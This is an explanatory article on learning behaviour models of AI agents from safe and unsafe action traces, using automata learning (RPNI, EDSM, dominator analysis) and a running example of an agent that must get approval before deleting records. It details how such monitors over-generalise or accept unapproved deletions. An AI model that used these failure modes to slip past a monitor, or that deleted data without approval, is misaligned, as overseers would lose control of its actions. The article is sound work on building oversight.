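# Learning models of AI agent behaviour from positive and negative action traces

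## What a behaviour model is and what traces can teach it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions. It calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. The software that runs the agent logs these actions, and the sequence from one run is called a trace. Some traces also record the agent's observations and the state of its environment. A behaviour model is learned from many traces and can be anything that accepts, rejects or scores a new run, such as a small state machine, a set of rules or a neural network. Engineers can use it to stop an agent in mid-run or to check a new version of the agent against the old one.

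Agents seldom repeat a run exactly, so the model has to generalise. But an unsafe run can differ from a safe one by a single missing step, so a model that treats similar runs alike may accept the unsafe one. This risk depends heavily on whether the model was learned only from runs that went well or also from some known to be bad.

### From raw log to trace

Suppose an agent that manages a customer database has to delete an outdated record. The raw log of one run may take pages to record a function call that fetches record 4417, the fields returned, the model's reasoning about whether the record is outdated, a message to a supervisor, the supervisor's approval, and a function call that deletes the record. Most of this has no bearing on safety. If *r* stands for reading a record, *a* for obtaining approval and *d* for deleting a record, the run can be written as *rad*. The agent's one safety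 rule is that deleting without approval is unsafe. To keep the example small, one approval covers every later deletion in the same run, so a run is unsafe exactly when some *d* has no *a* before it.

The abstraction is the mapping from the raw log to the letters, and somebody has to choose it before learning begins. If the supervisor approved the deletion of record 4417 and the agent deleted 4471, the trace is still *rad*, and a model cannot learn the difference from any number of such traces. Likewise, if the logger writes *a* whenever the agent asks for approval, whatever the answer, a model cannot learn to tell approval from refusal. An abstraction can also be too fine. If the symbols include record numbers, almost every run consists of symbols that no earlier run contained, so the learner has no repeated patterns to learn from.

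Process mining, the field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs, has long worked with the same objects. Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021), in *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things*, define a trace as a finite word over a set of activities, which fits *rad*. They also treat a log as a set, so a trace that occurred a thousand times counts once. The more usual choice is a multiset, where frequency signals importance, and most tools suggest ignoring infrequent traces. The choice matters for unsafe runs because a dangerous sequence that occurred once in ten thousand runs counts as much as any other trace in a set, while a learner that goes by frequency may discard it as noise.

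### Many models fit the same runs

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads actions one at a time and, at the end, accepts or rejects the sequence. The approval rule needs three states. The machine starts in "no approval yet", where *r* changes nothing, *a* leads to "approved" and *d* leads to "violated". Once it reaches "approved" or "violated", it stays there whatever the agent does. It rejects runs that end in "violated" and accepts all others.

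The learner has to infer this machine from traces. Suppose it gets three acceptable runs: *r* (the agent reads the record, finds it current and stops), *rad* and *rrad*. The most cautious model it can build is a prefix tree, a tree-shaped automaton with one state for each distinct beginning of a run. This tree has seven states, for the empty run, *r*, *ra*, *rad*, *rr*, *rra* and *rrad*. Three of them are accepting states, so the tree accepts exactly the recorded runs. It would reject an acceptable run in which the agent reads the record three times before asking permission, because that run was not recorded. This error is called under-generalisation.

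The other extreme is an automaton with a single state that loops on every action, so it accepts every run. It fits the three runs just as well, but it also accepts *rd*, which it should reject. Accepting a run that should be rejected is called over-generalisation.

Many models lie between the two. There are 120 possible runs of one to four actions (3 + 9 + 27 + 81), of which 62 obey the approval rule and 58 break it. Only three of the 120 were recorded, so a model can accept or reject any of the other 117 and still be consistent with the data. The five models below all accept the three recorded runs. Each model after the first accepts every run that the one above it accepts, and more.

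| Model | *rrrad* (safe) | *ard* (safe) | *rd* (unsafe) | *d* (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recorded runs | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| One or more reads, then optionally approval and deletion | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| No deletion before the first approval | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Any run that does not open with a deletion | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
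| Anything | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The middle row is the right one, but the three runs don't show that, so a learning algorithm has to pick a row by some built-in preference. State merging, for instance, generalises from the prefix tree by treating two of its states as one. Merging the state after *r* with the state after *rr* gives a model that allows any number of reads, while merging the state after *r* with the state after *ra* gives one that accepts *rd*. Both merges agree with all the data. Chesani and colleagues make the same point about logs in general, noting that with only positive examples, the user's choice of heuristic determines how many unseen traces the model accepts, from all of them to none. Adding a single run labelled "unsafe", *rd*, would rule out the last two rows of the table.

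### Gold's theorem

More accepted runs help less than one might expect. The classic result comes from E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In his setting, a language is any set of sequences, such as the set of acceptable runs. The learner knows that the target belongs to some class of languages. It receives an endless stream of the target's members, in any order and with repeats, in which every member appears at least once. After each example, it names a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its answer is correct and never changes, even if the learner doesn't know it has reached that point. To identify a class, it must do this for every language in the class and every possible stream.

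No learner can identify in the limit, from positive examples alone, a class of languages that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language (Gold's Theorem I.8, quoted and explained in Johnson, 2004, *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*). The languages of finite automata form such a class, because a prefix tree can accept exactly the runs in any finite set, and an automaton with a loop on the way to an accepting state accepts infinitely many runs.

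A cap on reads shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that, for privacy, the agent may read the record only a limited number of times before it asks for approval and deletes, and the learner doesn't know whether there is a cap or what it is. We can show the learner *rad* repeatedly until it settles on a cap of one, which it must eventually do if it can learn that language. We then mix in *rrad* until it moves to a cap of two, then *rrrad*, and so on forever. Together these runs form a valid stream for "any number of reads", yet the learner keeps returning to a finite cap and never settles on the right answer. A learner that guesses "any number" early has the opposite problem, because if there is a cap, no acceptable run will ever contradict its guess. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, attribute the whole difficulty of learning from positive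 examples to the fact that once the guess is a proper superset of the truth, no positive example can be a counterexample.

Labelled negatives solve this problem. The learner can answer "any number" until it sees a run labelled unacceptable for having too many reads, and from then on name the smallest cap that covers the acceptable runs so far. Gold showed that negatives help far more widely than this. If the stream contains every possible sequence, each with a label, a learner can identify the correct language from any countable collection, provided it can test whether a given sequence belongs to a given candidate. It can use a crude method, described by Kalavasis and colleagues, of listing the candidates and always naming the first one that agrees with every label so far. A label eventually rules out each wrong candidate listed before the right one. The method covers finite automata because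 they can all be listed.

Positive examples suffice for some narrower classes, and Dana Angluin worked out which in 1980. Every language in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members such that no other language in the class both contains that set and is a proper subset of the language. Any finite collection of languages meets this condition, including the five models in the table. A learner can start at the top row and move down only when the current model does not allow an acceptable run. This works only if the table includes the right model and the acceptable runs eventually show every permitted variation. An explicit prohibition, a rule that forbids some order of actions, also narrows the class.

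Johnson collects examples from cognitive science of people reading more into Gold's theorem than it proves, such as taking it as evidence about how children learn to speak. The theorem is about classes of languages. Any single language is learnable in Gold's sense, because a learner that always names that language is right about it. Whether a class is learnable depends on how its languages relate to each other, not on how complex each one is. The standard of success is also strict, because the learner has to be exactly right on every stream, including streams that an adversary has arranged to fool it. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which doesn't stop pocket calculators from working. Gold's theorem likewise doesn't rule out ordinary learning, which means getting something sufficiently similar to the target under normal conditions.

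However, Gold's standard is lax in that it sets no deadline. Johnson shows that if the learner must be right after a fixed number of examples, it can fail even on a class of two languages, because those examples may all belong to both. The same holds when the examples are labelled, so Gold's favourable result for negative examples does not guarantee that a learner will succeed with a log of five hundred runs.

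Theorists have tried relaxing the target instead. As early as 1974, Wharton studied a learner that may deviate slightly from the true language, according to the survey of earlier work in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026). A theorem in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) concerns a learner that remembers only its last guess. Exact identification can then fail with just three candidate languages, but for any finite collection the learner can still reach a guess that is wrong on at most finitely many sequences. A model whose only error is accepting *rd* therefore counts as approximately correct, yet an agent with that model as its only guard could delete a record without approval in every run.

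A learner can also be asked only to produce new acceptable sequences, without identifying all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that positive examples suffice for this in every countable collection, a result that Kalavasis and colleagues build on. So an agent with a narrow repertoire may behave well without anyone having located the boundary between safe and unsafe. A model that judges another system's runs does have to locate that boundary. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a similar case, a detector that must decide whether everything a language model can output lies within the set of correct statements. If it is trained only on correct statements, the detector can succeed in the limit for exactly the collections that a learner of Gold's kind could identify. If it also gets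 incorrect statements, labelled as such, it can succeed for every countable collection. If the statements are replaced with runs, the detector becomes a behaviour model that checks an agent. However, the proof allows the detector unlimited computation and, eventually, a label for every possible sequence, which no real log provides.

### What "negative" can mean

The negatives in these theorems are sequences outside the target. In practice, people use the word for runs that failed, runs that did harm and sequences that never occurred, and a learner that treats these as the same learns the wrong model.

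Suppose the record is outdated and the agent should delete it. In the run *rr*, the agent reads the record twice and stops, so it fails its task but does no harm. In the run *rd*, it deletes the record as the user wanted. A checker that looks only at the database afterwards will score this run as a success, even though the safety rule forbids it. Sorting the log by task success therefore gives the learner *rd* as a run to accept and *rr* as a run to reject, which is the reverse of how they should be labelled for safety.

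Failed runs also differ from harmful ones in that they can still be continued into acceptable runs. An agent that has got as far as *rr* can still ask for approval, delete the record and finish properly with *rrad*. But every run that begins with *rd* breaks the approval rule, even if approval arrives later. A learner may therefore reject all continuations of a run that broke the rule. If it did the same with failed runs, it would wrongly reject *rrad*.

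The run *ard*, with approval before the reading, is not in the log. Some methods treat its absence as evidence against it, but perhaps no supervisor happened to approve early. A sequence can be absent because it is impossible, because something blocked it, or because nobody has tried it yet. Johnson adds the formal objection that a learner that treats absence as indirect negative evidence still gets only positive examples, with no sequence explicitly labelled as outside the target, so Gold's theorem applies to it in full.

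In process mining, "negative" has an even looser meaning. Chesani and colleagues divide a log into positive and negative traces, but warn that the negative ones are not necessarily unwanted and may just be rare or have taken longer than expected. A reported gain from "negative traces" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what made them negative.

### Learning from a fixed log, or by asking

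In passive learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded traces and cannot ask for the labels of new ones. Alternatively, the learner can query somebody. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular sequence is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a whole model is right and, if not, for a sequence on which the model errs. For the table above, two membership queries are enough, because if *ard* is acceptable and *rd* is not, only the approval rule is left. Angluin's L\* algorithm uses both kinds of query to learn any finite automaton in polynomial time, which is not possible with either kind alone.

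It is hard to find someone who can answer a learner's queries about an agent. Running the agent shows what it does but not what it is allowed to do, and running *rd* on a live database deletes a record. A person can judge *rd* without running it, but to answer an equivalence query they would have to confirm that a model is correct for infinitely many runs. Passive learning doesn't require anyone to answer queries, which makes it appealing when only an old log is available. However, the log may lack the one sequence that would decide between two models, and a passive learner cannot query it.

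### Scoring a model

Studies of detection usually turn the labels round and call the unsafe run the "positive", because it is the thing to detect. A false alarm is then a safe run that the model rejects, and a missed unsafe run is one that it accepts. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a truly unsafe run. Recall is the share of unsafe runs that set off an alarm. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. (In process mining "precision" has a different sense: how well a model rejects unlikely traces.)

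A precision figure is hard to interpret without the share of unsafe runs in the test set. If 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe and a model raises 50 alarms, 15 of them correct, it misses 5 unsafe runs and raises 35 false alarms. Its precision is 30%, its recall 75% and its F1 about 0.43. It classifies 96% of all runs correctly, but a model that never raises an alarm would classify 98% correctly. On a test set in which half the runs are unsafe, the same model would have a precision of about 95% if its recall and its rate of false alarms among safe runs stayed the same.

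Many models give each run a score and leave the user to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. The usual measure for these models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two unsafe runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe runs score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how rare unsafe runs are, which makes test sets easier to compare. But it does not show how well a model performs at the threshold the user eventually sets. In this example, any threshold low enough to catch both unsafe runs also causes a false alarm on the safe run that scored 0.7.

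## Learning an automaton from accepted and rejected runs

State merging turns a prefix tree into an automaton that accepts more and more runs, and without a limit it would eventually accept them all. The RPNI algorithm (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, uses negative traces to limit the merging. It takes a fixed set of accepted runs and a fixed set of rejected runs and returns an automaton that agrees with every label. On a small log, one can follow the algorithm by hand and see the effect of each negative trace.

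### How RPNI merges states

*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version of the algorithm. This version first builds a prefix tree from only the accepted runs. It then sorts the tree's states by the prefixes they represent, with shorter prefixes first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. In this order, it tries to merge each state with every state before it.

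To merge two states, RPNI moves the later state's incoming and outgoing arrows to the earlier state. If both states had an arrow for the same action, the merged state now has two, but a deterministic automaton allows only one per action. RPNI therefore merges the two destinations too, and repeats this process, called folding, until no state has two arrows for the same action.

RPNI then runs the negative traces through the result. If the new automaton accepts any of them, RPNI undoes the merge. Otherwise the merge is final. RPNI doesn't need to check the positive traces, because merging can only enlarge the set of traces that an automaton accepts, as *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) points out. RPNI runs in polynomial time.

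### The same accepted runs with different negative traces

Suppose the log of the record-deleting agent contains two accepted runs, *ad* and *rad* (*r* for reading, *a* for approval, *d* for deletion). The prefix tree has six states, which in RPNI's order are the start, *a*, *r*, *ad*, *ra* and *rad*. Each state after the start is named after the actions that lead to it. Only *ad* and *rad* are accepting.

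With no negative trace, RPNI keeps every merge it tries:

1. It merges *a* into the start. Approval now loops on the start state, and the deletion arrow that used to leave *a* leaves the start instead. The automaton accepts any number of *a*'s followed by *d* or by *rad*. "Any number" includes zero, so it already accepts *d*, deletion without approval.
2. It merges *r* into the start, so reading loops there too. The start already has an arrow for *a*, which leads back to itself, so *ra* folds into the start. Then *rad* folds into *ad*, because both follow a deletion from the same state. The automaton accepts any mix of *a* and *r* followed by *d*.
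3. It merges *ad* into the start, which becomes an accepting state with a loop for every action. Only one state is left, and it accepts every run.

Now suppose the log also contains the unsafe run *d*, in which the agent deletes the record straight away. The very first merge fails.

| Merge tried | What the automaton would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* into the start | any number of *a*'s, then *d* or *rad* | undone, accepts *d* |
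| *r* into the start (*ra* folds into *a*, *rad* into *ad*) | any number of *r*'s, then *ad* | kept |
| *ad* into the start | any mix of *r* and *ad* | kept |
| the two remaining states | every run | undone, accepts *d* |

The final automaton rejects *d*, as it must, and also rejects *rd*, which was not in the training data. It accepts no unsafe run, because it allows a deletion only directly after an approval. But the learner has under-generalised, so the automaton wrongly rejects *ard*, in which the agent gets approval, reads the record and then deletes it. It also wrongly rejects *add*, which has two deletions under one approval, and even *a* on its own.

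If the recorded unsafe run is *rd* instead of *d*, the outcome is worse.

| Merge tried | What the automaton would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* into the start | any number of *a*'s, then *d* or *rad* | kept |
| *r* into the start (*ra* folds into the start, *rad* into *ad*) | any mix of *a* and *r*, then *d* | undone, accepts *rd* |
| *ad* into the start | any mix of *a* and *d*, alone or followed by *rad* | kept |
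| *ra* into the start (*rad* folds into the start) | any mix of *a*, *d* and *ra* | kept |
| the two remaining states | every run | undone, accepts *rd* |

This automaton rejects *rd* and accepts *d*. The error comes from the merge in the first row, which makes immediate deletion acceptable. The negative trace *rd* doesn't rule out that merge, because after the merge, a read still leads to a separate state from which the agent cannot delete.

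The table below shows how many runs each final automaton accepts, out of the 120 possible runs of one to four actions. The last row comes from a log with both unsafe runs.

| Negative traces | Accepted by the final automaton | Safe runs accepted (of 62) | Unsafe runs accepted (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | every run | 62 | 58 |
| *d* | any mix of *r* and *ad* | 11 | 0 |
| *rd* | any mix of *a*, *d* and *ra* | 28 | 20 |
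| *d* and *rd* | any mix of *r* and *ad* | 11 | 0 |

A negative trace affects the learned automaton only by blocking merges. Once *d* is in the log, adding *rd* or any other unsafe run changes nothing, because none of the merges RPNI keeps produces an automaton that accepts one. But a log with *rd* and a thousand other unsafe runs that all start with a read produces the same automaton as *rd* alone, and that automaton still accepts *d*. Such a log is plausible, since an agent that nearly always reads a record before deleting it will also read first in most of its unsafe runs. Which unsafe runs the log contains therefore matters at least as much as how many it contains.

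The outcome also depends on the order of the letters in the alphabet, even if the agent and its rule stay the same. If the order were *r*, *a*, *d*, RPNI would merge *r* into the start before it tried *a*. Merging *a* would then make the automaton accept *rd*, so RPNI would undo that merge, and *rd* alone would lead to the automaton that accepts no unsafe run.

### Characteristic samples

For any finite automaton, there is a set of labelled runs called a characteristic sample. If the log contains this set, RPNI returns an automaton that accepts exactly the same language as the original, even if the log also contains other correctly labelled runs.

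*Automata learning* (Chu, 2024) defines such a sample by two conditions, illustrated here with the approval rule. The rule has two states from which a run can still become acceptable, "no approval yet" and "approved". The shortest runs that reach them are the empty run and *a*, respectively. These two runs and their one-action extensions, leaving out *d* because no further actions can make it acceptable, give six beginnings: the empty run, *a*, *r*, *aa*, *ad* and *ar*.

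- The sample must contain every beginning on the list that is itself acceptable, and for any other it must contain an accepted run that starts with it. Here all six are acceptable.
- If one of the two shortest runs and one of the six beginnings lead to different states, the sample must contain an ending that tells them apart, so that one is accepted with it and the other rejected. Here the ending *d* always works. It adds *aad*, *add* and *ard* to the accepted runs, and *d* and *rd* to the rejected ones.

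This makes nine accepted runs and two rejected ones. RPNI merges *r* into the start and merges *aa*, *ad* and *ar* into *a*. It undoes every merge between the start and an approved state, because the merged automaton would accept *d*. The final automaton is exactly the approval rule. The rejected runs are the same two as in the last row of the table above, where RPNI accepted only 11 of the 62 safe runs, so the difference comes entirely from the accepted runs. Rejected runs can block a wrong merge, but only an accepted run such as *ard* can show that reading after approval is allowed.

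An agent's log may not contain such a sample. The sample needs a run in which the agent obtains approval and then stops, and one in which it asks twice before a single deletion, but a competent agent has little reason to do either. The sample also needs an unsafe run that begins with a deletion, which engineers hope never happens. No one can check whether a log is sufficient without already knowing the right automaton. In the theory Chu describes, a teacher who knows the automaton computes the sample from it, and the sample's size is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

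That bound helps little when the automaton is huge. Chu gives the example of binary strings with a 0 at a fixed distance from the end, for which the number of states grows exponentially with the distance. A similarly simple rule for the agent would allow deletion only if approval came exactly ten steps earlier. The automaton would have to track which of the last ten steps were approvals, which takes more than a thousand states.

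Soubki and Heinz (2023) found that state-merging algorithms did poorly compared with neural networks on MLRegTest, a benchmark of formal languages, although RPNI's theoretical guarantee would suggest better results. They note that the networks had hundreds of thousands of parameters, while the merging algorithms are much simpler.

### Merging where the evidence is strongest

When the log is sparse, a merge may pass the check only because the log lacks the run that would refute it. Most merges are then guesses, and a wrong guess puts false constraints on every later merge. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) describe how right or wrong decisions snowball, making the early merges critical, in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*. Their remedy, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), drops RPNI's fixed order and performs the merge with the most supporting evidence.

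EDSM starts from a prefix tree built from both accepted and rejected runs, so each state is accepting, rejecting or unlabelled. For each possible merge, it works out which states the merge would combine and compares their labels. Each label that is checked against another and matches adds one point to the merge's score, and a single conflict rules the merge out. Matching a label with an unlabelled state adds nothing, because it could not have revealed a wrong merge. An earlier proposal counted all the labels on runs passing through the two states, which Lang and colleagues regard as a serious mistake because it includes labels the merge does not test.

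A faster version colours the states to limit which merges it considers. Red states are settled and cannot merge with one another. Blue states are the direct successors of red ones, and all other states are white. At first only the start state is red. The algorithm scores every pair of a red and a blue state. If some blue state cannot merge with any red one, it turns red. Otherwise the algorithm performs the merge with the highest score. Turning states red has to take priority over merging, so that many candidates accumulate before the algorithm chooses a merge. When Lang and colleagues reversed the priority on 100 test problems, the median error rose from 0.4% to 39%.

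With *ad* and *rad* accepted and only *rd* rejected, EDSM avoids RPNI's first mistake. Merging the state reached by *a* into the start state compares no labels, so it scores 0. Merging the state reached by *r* into the start state also merges the end states of *rad* and *ad*, which are both accepting, so it scores 1 and goes first. After that merge, the start state's deletion arrow leads to a rejecting state, because *rd* was rejected. The state reached by *a* can no longer merge with the start state, because *ad* was accepted. Every remaining merge scores 0, so after one step the log gives EDSM no further evidence for choosing a merge, and it has to guess.

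Lang and colleagues estimate how much evidence is needed to learn an automaton with 64 states and two symbols, which takes at most 65 merges to build. If each label comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, and the comparisons are independent, ten comparisons per merge give about a 93% chance that all the merges are correct. In the competition problems of this size, the best first merge had a score of 19, 13 or 5, depending on the number of training strings. EDSM could solve the problems with scores of 19 and 13, but not the one with 5.

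The competition used random automata with roughly 64 to 512 states, and a problem counted as solved if a program labelled at least 99% of unseen strings correctly. Participants solved nine of the twelve official problems, but not the three largest with the sparsest data. In a later comparison on 1,000 random problems with 2,000 training strings each, an older merging algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin solved 26, the red-blue version of EDSM solved 311, and a version that considers every pair of states solved 379. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still describes EDSM as the state of the art for passive learning of finite automata.

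However, it can fail abruptly. For 64-state automata, an early version had a median error of 0.4% with 2,499 training strings but about 48% with 1,521, hardly better than guessing. The conditions were also favourable, because the organisers drew the strings uniformly at random and labelled the states by coin flips. The strings therefore covered all parts of the automaton, and about half were rejected. An agent's log may instead contain very few unsafe runs, all of them variations on the same mistake.

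### The smallest consistent automaton

Another way to avoid depending on the order of merges is to look for the smallest automaton that agrees with all the labels. Finding it is computationally hard. Gold showed in 1978 that deciding whether any automaton with at most *k* states accepts all the positive runs and rejects all the negative ones is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is thought unlikely.

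Gold proved his result for Mealy machines, which produce an output on every transition and can be more compact than ordinary finite automata, but for decades people cited it as if he had proved it for ordinary automata. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) shows that two published adaptations of his proof to ordinary automata with two symbols were wrong, one of them in a standard textbook. It also gives a correct proof, so the result does hold for these automata.

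*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) recounts a 2020 proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof translates the problem of colouring a graph, so that no two connected points share a colour, into a set of labelled runs. Each point becomes a first action, and each connection becomes a second action that is accepted after one of its end points and rejected after the other. The automaton therefore cannot be in the same state after both points. The graph can be coloured with *K* colours if and only if an automaton with *K* + 1 states fits the runs. Choosing which states to merge is therefore as hard as graph colouring, which is NP-complete.

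Even approximating the smallest automaton is hard in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the minimum. Dumitru and colleagues prove that the exact problem stays NP-complete even with more detailed labels, when the data consist of a single run over two symbols with a label after every action. The problem is easy in some cases, such as when the log contains every possible run up to a sufficient length. RPNI is fast on any log because it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest automaton.

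The smallest automaton need not be the safe one. With *ad* and *rad* accepted and *d* rejected, a two-state automaton that accepts every run containing an *a* is enough. But it also accepts *da*, in which the agent deletes the record and asks for approval afterwards. The approval rule needs three states, so a perfect search for the smallest automaton would not return it.

### Mislabelled runs

RPNI treats every label as certain. If the same trace appears with both labels, no automaton can fit the log, so the log is not valid input for the algorithm. This can happen even if people label every run correctly, because an abstraction that omits record numbers can give a safe run and an unsafe run the same trace.

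A wrong label on a single trace does more insidious harm. Take the log with *ad* and *rad* accepted and *d* rejected, from which RPNI learned an automaton that accepts no unsafe run. Suppose an overcautious reviewer now marks the safe run *rrad* as unsafe. One might expect the model to become stricter. Instead, RPNI proceeds as follows:

1. It undoes the merge of *a* into the start, which would accept *d*.
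2. It undoes the merge of *r* into the start, which would accept *rrad*. This merge was correct.
3. It tries to merge *r* into *a*. The result accepts neither *d* nor *rrad*, so this wrong merge is kept, and a read now counts as an approval.
4. It merges *ad* into the start, and then *ra* into *a*.

A false label of "unsafe" has made the model accept *rd*, an unsafe run that it rejected before. RPNI would have learned the same automaton if the reviewer had instead marked *rd* as acceptable and left *rrad* out.

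*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) sketches a version of state merging that tolerates mislabelling. It assumes that the error rate is known. For each possible merge, it counts the observations that would disagree with the majority, and it rejects the merge if at least that many disagreements would be too unlikely to occur by chance. For example, with an error rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, a merge that covers 100 observations is allowed with three disagreements, because three or more occur by chance about 8% of the time, but rejected with four, because four or more occur only about 2% of the time.

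Given 200 traces from a simulated car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time, the method returned the model of an alarm that works correctly. The failures were real malfunctions in this simulation, so the model should have included them. Leaving them out would have been right if they were recording errors. A learner that tolerates some noise could similarly produce a model of an AI agent that omits its occasional deletion of a record without approval.

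### State merging in current software

Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) added a general implementation of red-blue merging to AALpy, an open-source Python library for automata learning. The user mainly supplies two functions, one that decides whether two states are compatible and one that scores a merge. Without a scoring function, the program accepts the first merge that works, which gives RPNI, and implementing EDSM takes a few more lines of code.

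The EDSM scoring function printed in the paper differs slightly from the original because it counts every state a merge eliminates, labelled or not. When *r* merges into the start in the small log above, three pairs of states fold together, so the score is 3. Lang and colleagues would give 1, because only one pair has labels to compare. The two scores are the same if the traces record an output at every step, as in the data AALpy mainly handles. If each run has only one label, at its end, the printed function also counts pairs that could not have conflicted.

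AALpy also builds its tree from all the traces, while the version of RPNI by Guha and colleagues uses only the accepted ones. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) describes the same kind of tree, in which a merge fails if it would join an accepting state with a rejecting one. Using this tree changes the outcome on the log with *d* as its only negative trace. Taking the states in the order *a*, *d*, *r*, the algorithm cannot merge *a* into the start, but it can merge the rejecting state *d* into it, because the start has no label yet. It then merges *r* into the start and *ad* into *a*. The final automaton rejects *d* but accepts *da*, because the algorithm does not make violations permanent. Two implementations of RPNI can therefore learn different automata from the same log, one of which accepts unsafe runs.

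The compatibility function can prevent this. In one example, von Berg and Aichernig forbid merges between states that differ in whether a car is locked or whether it is open. For the record-deleting agent, an engineer could forbid merges between states with and without an approval. From *ad* and *rad* alone, RPNI would then learn a model that accepts any number of reads, followed by one approval and any number of deletions. This model accepts no unsafe run even though the log contains no negative traces, but the engineer had to know beforehand that approval matters.

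Speed is rarely an obstacle. Von Berg and Aichernig report that they learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. On the Abbadingo data, their implementation of RPNI was about seven times slower than the one in the Java library LearnLib. They attribute this mainly to Python and to the generality of their code.

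## Models learned from successful runs only

RPNI relies on rejected runs to limit its merging. Several recent systems for checking AI agents learn only from successful runs and limit generalisation in other ways.

### The case for leaving out unsafe runs

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that a working agent produces successful runs in normal operation, while an expert may need hours to find the faulty steps in one failed run. Labels for faulty steps are also ambiguous, because annotators usually can't rerun the agent from a corrected step to see whether it would then have succeeded.

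Unsafe runs are even harder to collect, since engineers try to prevent them and can't stage them on a live database. No collection of them is complete. RPNI still accepted *d* when given a thousand unsafe runs that all began with a read. A model of allowed behaviour can reject any run that doesn't fit it, including attacks nobody has thought of. At the extreme, a prefix tree built from safe runs accepts no unsafe runs. Gold's theorem limits how exactly a learner can find the boundary between safe and unsafe runs from safe runs alone, but an engineer who would rather refuse a safe run than permit an unsafe one may not need the exact boundary.

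Computer security has used this idea for decades. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of system calls characterise the normal behaviour of Unix programs, and that deviations from these sequences indicate an attack, as Dang recounts in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (2026).

*TrajAD* (2026) disputes the view that negative traces are dispensable, calling annotated negative samples "essential for learning to identify anomalies". *AgenTracer* (2025) weakens the argument that annotated failures are too hard to obtain, because it generates them automatically and trains a model on them to trace the source of a failure. However, generating failures automatically doesn't ensure that the collection covers every kind of failure.

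### States that every successful run passes through

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) presents a method that learns a model of correct behaviour from as few as two to ten passing runs. In the paper's example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. A correct run may or may not show a loading screen, but it must reach the main window. The method therefore has to separate optional states from essential ones.

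It does this with dominators, a concept from compiler theory. In a graph with one starting state, a state *x* dominates a state *y* if every path from the start to *y* passes through *x*. The main window dominates the search results. The loading screen doesn't, because some path goes round it. The method has three steps:

1. It records each passing run as a chain of screenshots, linked by the agent's clicks and keystrokes.
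2. It merges the chains into one graph by treating matching screenshots as a single state. The paths branch where runs differ and rejoin where they match again.
3. From each final state, it moves back to the nearest dominator, then to that state's nearest dominator, and so on to the start. The states on this route are essential and all others are optional.

To decide whether two screenshots match, the program first compares them using three quick measures: a perceptual hash, a structural similarity index and the share of changed pixels. If all three clearly indicate a match, it merges the states. If the measures are ambiguous, it sends both images to a multimodal language model such as GPT-5.1 with a prompt asking whether the differences are meaningful. The prompt gives window decorations, small font differences and timestamps as examples of meaningless differences, and different validation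 errors, data or controls as examples of meaningful ones.

This comparison is the method's abstraction, and mistakes in it can make the check too strict or too lenient. For example, the language model may treat two images of the same approval screen as different states. If this happens during learning, some runs pass through one state and some through the other, so neither dominates the end and approval becomes optional. The same mistake during a later check makes approval seem to be missing, so the program rejects a good run.

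To check a new run, the program looks for the essential states in the right order and allows any other states in between. Coverage is the share of essential states that the program finds. The run passes if it ends in the expected state and its coverage reaches a threshold, typically 100%. Otherwise the program lists the missing states, so an engineer can see why the run failed.

With few training runs, a state can look essential by coincidence. If a loading screen appears in 80% of good runs, the chance that it appears in all three training runs is 51%. The check would then reject the one in five good runs that lack it. With ten training runs, the chance of this mistake falls to 11%.

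### The VS Code experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 28 runs of a computer-use agent working with a custom VS Code extension. Passing runs came from a virtual machine with the extension installed, and runs with a simulated product bug came from a second machine without it. They learned the model from three passing runs and tested it on the other 25, which comprised 11 passing runs, 11 with the product bug and three in which the agent made an error.

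The check classified all 25 correctly, but attributed only eight of the 11 bugs and one of the three agent errors to the right cause. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* presents dominator analysis as the basis of a "Trust Layer" for its Copilot coding agents.

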